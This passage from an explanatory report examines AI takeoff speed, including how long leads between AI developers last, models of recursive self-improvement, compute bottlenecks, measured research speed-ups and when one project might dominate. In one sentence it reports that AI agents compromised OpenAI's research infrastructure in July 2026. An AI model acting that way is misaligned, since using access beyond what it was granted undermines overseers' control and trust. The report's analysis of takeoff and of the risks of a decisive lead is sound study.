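| Changes of leader | Frequent, between projects with very similar scores | Natural lags, weakly |
| Source of the lead | One very large published idea, much computing power and many smaller gains | Unclear |
| The lag when the whole field speeds up | No clear trend in general ability | Unclear |

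On the whole, natural lags explain the gaps between today's developers better than hard technical steps do. The strongest evidence is that no important advance of the reasoning-model era seems to have stayed with one developer for even a year. If hard steps caused the gaps, at least a few advances should have stayed with one developer that long, unless all of them were easy to copy. An advance kept secret inside a laboratory would not appear in this record, although one that gave its owner a large advantage in released products would be hard to hide for long.

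The evidence is weaker for the last step before takeoff. R1 and GLM-5.3 followed products that their developers could study, or at least read about. A laboratory that used a breakthrough only for its own research would give its rivals much less to learn from.

The most important question these data leave open is how faster research affects lags. AI has taken on a growing share of AI research since 2025, and Kokotajlo's correction implies that lags should shrink if everyone shares the extra speed. Epoch AI's average lag was three months in October 2025 and four in the first part of 2026. The lack of a decline could mean that each developer keeps most of the gain from its own AI, as the natural-lag model requires, or that research had not yet sped up enough for such a rough average to show it.

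## What models of automated AI research say about takeoff speed

An ordinary lag between projects is decisive only if takeoff is short enough, so the natural-lag model depends on how long takeoff will last. Because nobody has seen a takeoff, estimates of its length come from models of how quickly AI could improve itself and, more recently, from measurements inside AI companies.

### The feedback loop and its threshold

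Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, and that research leads to better software. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because good ideas get harder to find and each improvement may therefore take more extra research than the last one made possible.

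Takeoff speed depends on how much more efficient a project's software becomes each time the project doubles its total research effort. Software that is twice as efficient does the same work with half the computing power. Suppose AI does all of a project's research on a fixed number of chips. The project has put in 100 units of effort so far and now puts in 100 a year, so doubling the total takes a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the project upgrades its AI researchers only after each doubling.

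If each doubling of total effort doubles efficiency twice, the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers after the first year. Together they put in 400 units of effort a year. The project needs 200 more units to double its total again, which takes six months, and the next doubling takes three.

If each doubling of effort brings only half a doubling of efficiency, the first doubling makes the software 1.41 times as efficient. The AI researchers then put in 141 units a year, so the second doubling of effort takes 17 months and the third takes two years. The software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

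Progress would speed up if each doubling of effort more than doubled efficiency, and most estimates are fairly close to that threshold of one doubling. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of effort in the example would take 13% less time than the one before. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, and lists other central estimates from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. These ranges are too wide to tell whether progress would speed up or slow down.

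Tadepalli's second condition is that AI keeps taking over the tasks people still do, because efficiency helps only with tasks that AI can do. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, research would go only ten times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

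That rate is probably fast enough, so efficiency is the condition more likely to fail. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The simulations draw their inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Estimates of how quickly efficiency improves range from about 9% to more than threefold a year, though the lowest leaves out gains that depend on model size.

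### How long the models expect takeoff to last

In 2023, Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them. The forecast was based on growth in computing power as well as better software. It also predates the AI agents that now do much of the coding at AI companies, so it is best read as an early attempt.

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, each with a delay built into it.

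| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

The loops that are more likely to speed up are also slower. Forethought puts the chance of speeding up at about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% for all three loops. It calls these probabilities very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Takeoff could therefore start at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and take a long time to become very fast, or it could start with a burst of software progress that slows after about a thousandfold gain.

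A software-only explosion would be the fastest kind of takeoff and the most likely to have a single winner. Forethought expects it to concentrate power among those who own the AI chips and algorithms. If chip design matters too, Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries that supply chipmakers would share some of that power. If takeoff also needs many new factories, China's industrial base would matter much more.

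The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. The group has since moved its dates earlier. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, all six forecasters in a November 2026 update expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will also match the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work before 2028. If both happened in 2027, less than a year would separate them.

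METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date than the AI Futures model and uses 8 parameters instead of 33. It doesn't rely on AI fully automating coding or having better research judgement than people. In most of its simulations, research output still rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. The two models therefore differ more on when AI research will speed up than on whether it will. However, METR's model dates from February 2026, before its staff measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

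### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs. If the supply of chips limits how many experiments a project can run, a hundred times as many AI researchers may only help it choose better experiments.

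Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their main model it can do so quite easily, and AI could keep speeding up its own improvement without many more chips. Their other model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that model, labour can hardly replace computing power at all, and research can't speed up much unless the supply of chips grows too. They had little data on wages or on computing power used for research, so their work doesn't settle how easily labour can replace computing power, though it shows that much depends on the answer.

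Another measure of the bottleneck is how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that they would have to work about five times as fast. Anthropic thought doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, which means working about forty times as fast. If these relationships held at any speed, researchers who worked a hundred times as fast would speed up progress about sevenfold on Redwood's guess and 2.4-fold on Anthropic's, so the same advance would take about three times as long on Anthropic's figures.

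Later evidence suggests the number is well below forty. By October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, but people probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, progress doubled with an even smaller gain in productivity.

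A shortage of chips for training could also hold back takeoff. Some improvements in algorithms, such as the transformer, are worth much more in large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals training computing power multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, computing power and the quality of the algorithms. With computing power at 10, raising the quality of the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the project has more chips. But developers may have found methods that favor large models because they were building ever larger ones, and they might look for other kinds if chips ran short.

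A bottleneck would lengthen takeoff, which favours several projects, but it would also favour the project with the most chips. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

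### How much AI already speeds up research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the time staff spend on it. It then had Claude rate how far AI had automated each kind in each month, on a scale from 0 to 5. Claude counted as leading a task if it took a high-level request and did most of the work, and a person approved the result. Globaia notes that none of the work was fully automated.

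The ratings are rough. Claude's ratings exactly matched staff ratings 59% of the time, and two staff members agreed exactly with each other only 35% of the time. Tadepalli points out that outsiders can't repeat the exercise because Anthropic hasn't published the list of tasks or the individual ratings. Still, the rise since February is too large to be easily explained by disagreements of this size.

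The share of the work that AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research, though. Even if Claude had done its 26% instantly and all the other work had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require AI to help considerably with the other three quarters too.

After an 11-week investigation, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one.

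This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check much of it. For the public report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The tests also cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

AI can speed up research without the speedup becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for it to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and staff came to report that they were four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. Meeting the 15% threshold over those 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold gain, and the reported fourfold gain is probably an overestimate.

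So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger. METR's later finding fits either a loop that feeds on itself or a single jump. Globaia reports that in the AI Futures model, a single jump would produce as much progress in 2027 as two years at the old pace, while a self-feeding loop would produce as much as four to five years.

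A spurt of progress could look like the start of takeoff and then run out. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI is good at improving, and half from one it can't improve. Even if AI eliminated the first half, training would still cost half as much as before. Anyone who measured progress during the spurt might expect it to continue, especially if they had no data on which parts of training were improving.

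### Whether the leading projects are speeding up together

When projects share a speed-up, the lag between them shortens, so it matters whether Anthropic's rivals are speeding up too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

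We can't directly compare OpenAI's 3.1 with Anthropic's 26%, because OpenAI's figure measures agents' running time and Anthropic's measures who leads the work. An agent may run all day without achieving much, and OpenAI says people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But both measures rose steeply between spring and August 2026, which suggests at least two of the leading projects began to automate research at about the same time.

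The models' test results are less clear. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been partly catching up with the others, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models to the tests, which would make their recent progress look slower than it was.

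Some of the acceleration is common to the whole field. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which several developers had within months of one another.

A modest difference in pace could create a lag as long as today's. If two projects started level and worked for a year, one at twice the old pace and the other at 1.5 times, the slower one would end up four months behind. The lag would keep growing if the difference in pace came from the leader's own AI and kept growing too.

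Accidents can also change which company is ahead. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. The leading companies are sometimes only two weeks apart, so a safety pause or a failed training run can erase a company's entire lead.

### Whether automated research is easier to keep private

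80,000 Hours reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had three models better than any it had released, and that rivals couldn't study or distil them. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone don't clearly show an acceleration, but that one appears when METR includes unreleased models.

Anthropic removed details of its methods from METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the details risks "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, rivals don't yet know these methods but could copy them from a written report, though Anthropic also has a commercial reason for secrecy.

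Automation may also slow the spread of methods between projects. OpenAI says that its researchers now ask colleagues for technical help less often, and that one team has stopped holding sessions for people who need help with their experiments. As agents take over this kind of work, fewer employees may need to know how to do it, so a rival might learn less by hiring one of them.

But theft becomes more valuable, because someone who steals the weights of an AI researcher gets the researcher as well as its methods. According to Globaia, the AI Futures update says China could probably steal the leader's training recipe and follow within a few months.

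Automation probably makes AI research harder to copy by ordinary means and more rewarding to steal. A leader with good security could keep most of its progress private, as the natural-lag model requires. Without good security, it might lose months of work in a single theft, even if it published nothing and sold no access to its best model.

### Takeoff beside today's lags

The best open-weight models and most of the leading Chinese projects trail the frontier by roughly three to seven months. The cases below show what a lag of that length would mean in a software-only takeoff, assuming AI does all the research, each project keeps its progress private, and the number of chips stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software efficiency has tripled each year, or doubled about every eight months. Most of the cases start at twice that pace, with efficiency doubling in about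 four months.

The last two columns compare the projects' efficiency when the leader reaches a thousandfold gain.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Time for the first doubling of efficiency | Time for a thousandfold gain | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | Leader's advantage with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 months | 8 years | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
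| 1.2 | 4 months | 25 months | 4 times | 17 times |
| 2 | 4 months | 13 months | 64 times | 300 times |
| 2 | 1 month | 3.3 months | 850 times | Follower has not begun |

In Bostrom's one-year example, the leader won by reaching superintelligence before its rival reached crossover. If a thousandfold gain counts as superintelligence and full automation as crossover, only the last case produces a single winner, and only when the follower is seven months behind. With a three-month lag, the follower reaches full automation about nine days before the leader reaches a thousandfold gain. In the first two cases, several projects would probably go through takeoff together. The third is harder to predict, because the leader gets far ahead while the follower is already improving quickly.

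The result depends heavily on the starting pace. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software as a whole improves tenfold a year. At twice that pace, efficiency would double in under two months, and the thousandfold gain in the third case would take about six months. A project three months behind would then still start in time, but one seven months behind would start too late.

But an advantage in efficiency can sound larger than it is. Forethought's conversion equates the jump in ability from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with an efficiency gain of somewhat more than a thousandfold, so a 64-fold advantage is worth a little over half of such a jump. The leader could instead use the advantage to run 64 times as many AI researchers as its rival on the same number of chips. That would be a huge advantage in research, but it wouldn't immediately give the leader control of anything else.

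The third case also requires the tenth doubling to take only about five days, but training a new model now takes about three months. Developers can improve a finished model faster than that, and AI might shorten training. If training still took three months, though, the last doublings would take much longer than in the table, and a rival three months behind would be only about one model behind.

A lag of three to seven months is only 8% to 19% of Davidson's three years, so his estimate leads to much the same conclusion as the slower cases. A single winner is more likely in the self-feeding version of the AI Futures forecast. If 2027 brought four to five years of progress, a three-month lag would equal at least a year of progress at the old pace, and a seven-month lag would equal two to three years. American companies led Chinese ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025 without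 coming close to dominating them, so a lead of one year's progress may well not be enough to dominate, and nobody has tested a lead of three years.

A single winner is less likely among the leading companies, which are often only weeks apart. For one company to finish a thousandfold gain in efficiency before a rival one month behind began its own, the first doubling would have to take only about nine days, even if each doubling of effort doubled efficiency twice. A lag that short could still matter if the leader's own AI lengthened it first.

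### How far forecasts differ

In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. The questions differ, but the survey's estimates are hard to reconcile with Clark's.

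Some forecasters have recently been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Three months before METR's report, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance of progress as fast as METR found. But this conclusion rests on one company's data. Globaia reports that the newsletter *Scheme* suggests one larger training run might explain the jump. If so, and the real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times, *Scheme* projects superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

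Faster AI research also doesn't necessarily make a project more powerful. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that help improve AI, and Cunningham and colleagues think progress in these may speed up before progress in others. A project might then be years ahead in programming and mathematics but hardly ahead at persuading people, running factories or fighting a war. Its research lead would take time to spread to the abilities that could let it dominate its rivals.

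Models of this kind are also a poor test of the hard-step model. They extend smooth trends and usually treat the field, or a single company, as one project, so they can't represent a discovery that only one project makes. For example, one project might find a way to predict from small experiments what a very large model will do. It could then replace most of its largest experiments with research by AI, while its rivals still had to wait for more chips.
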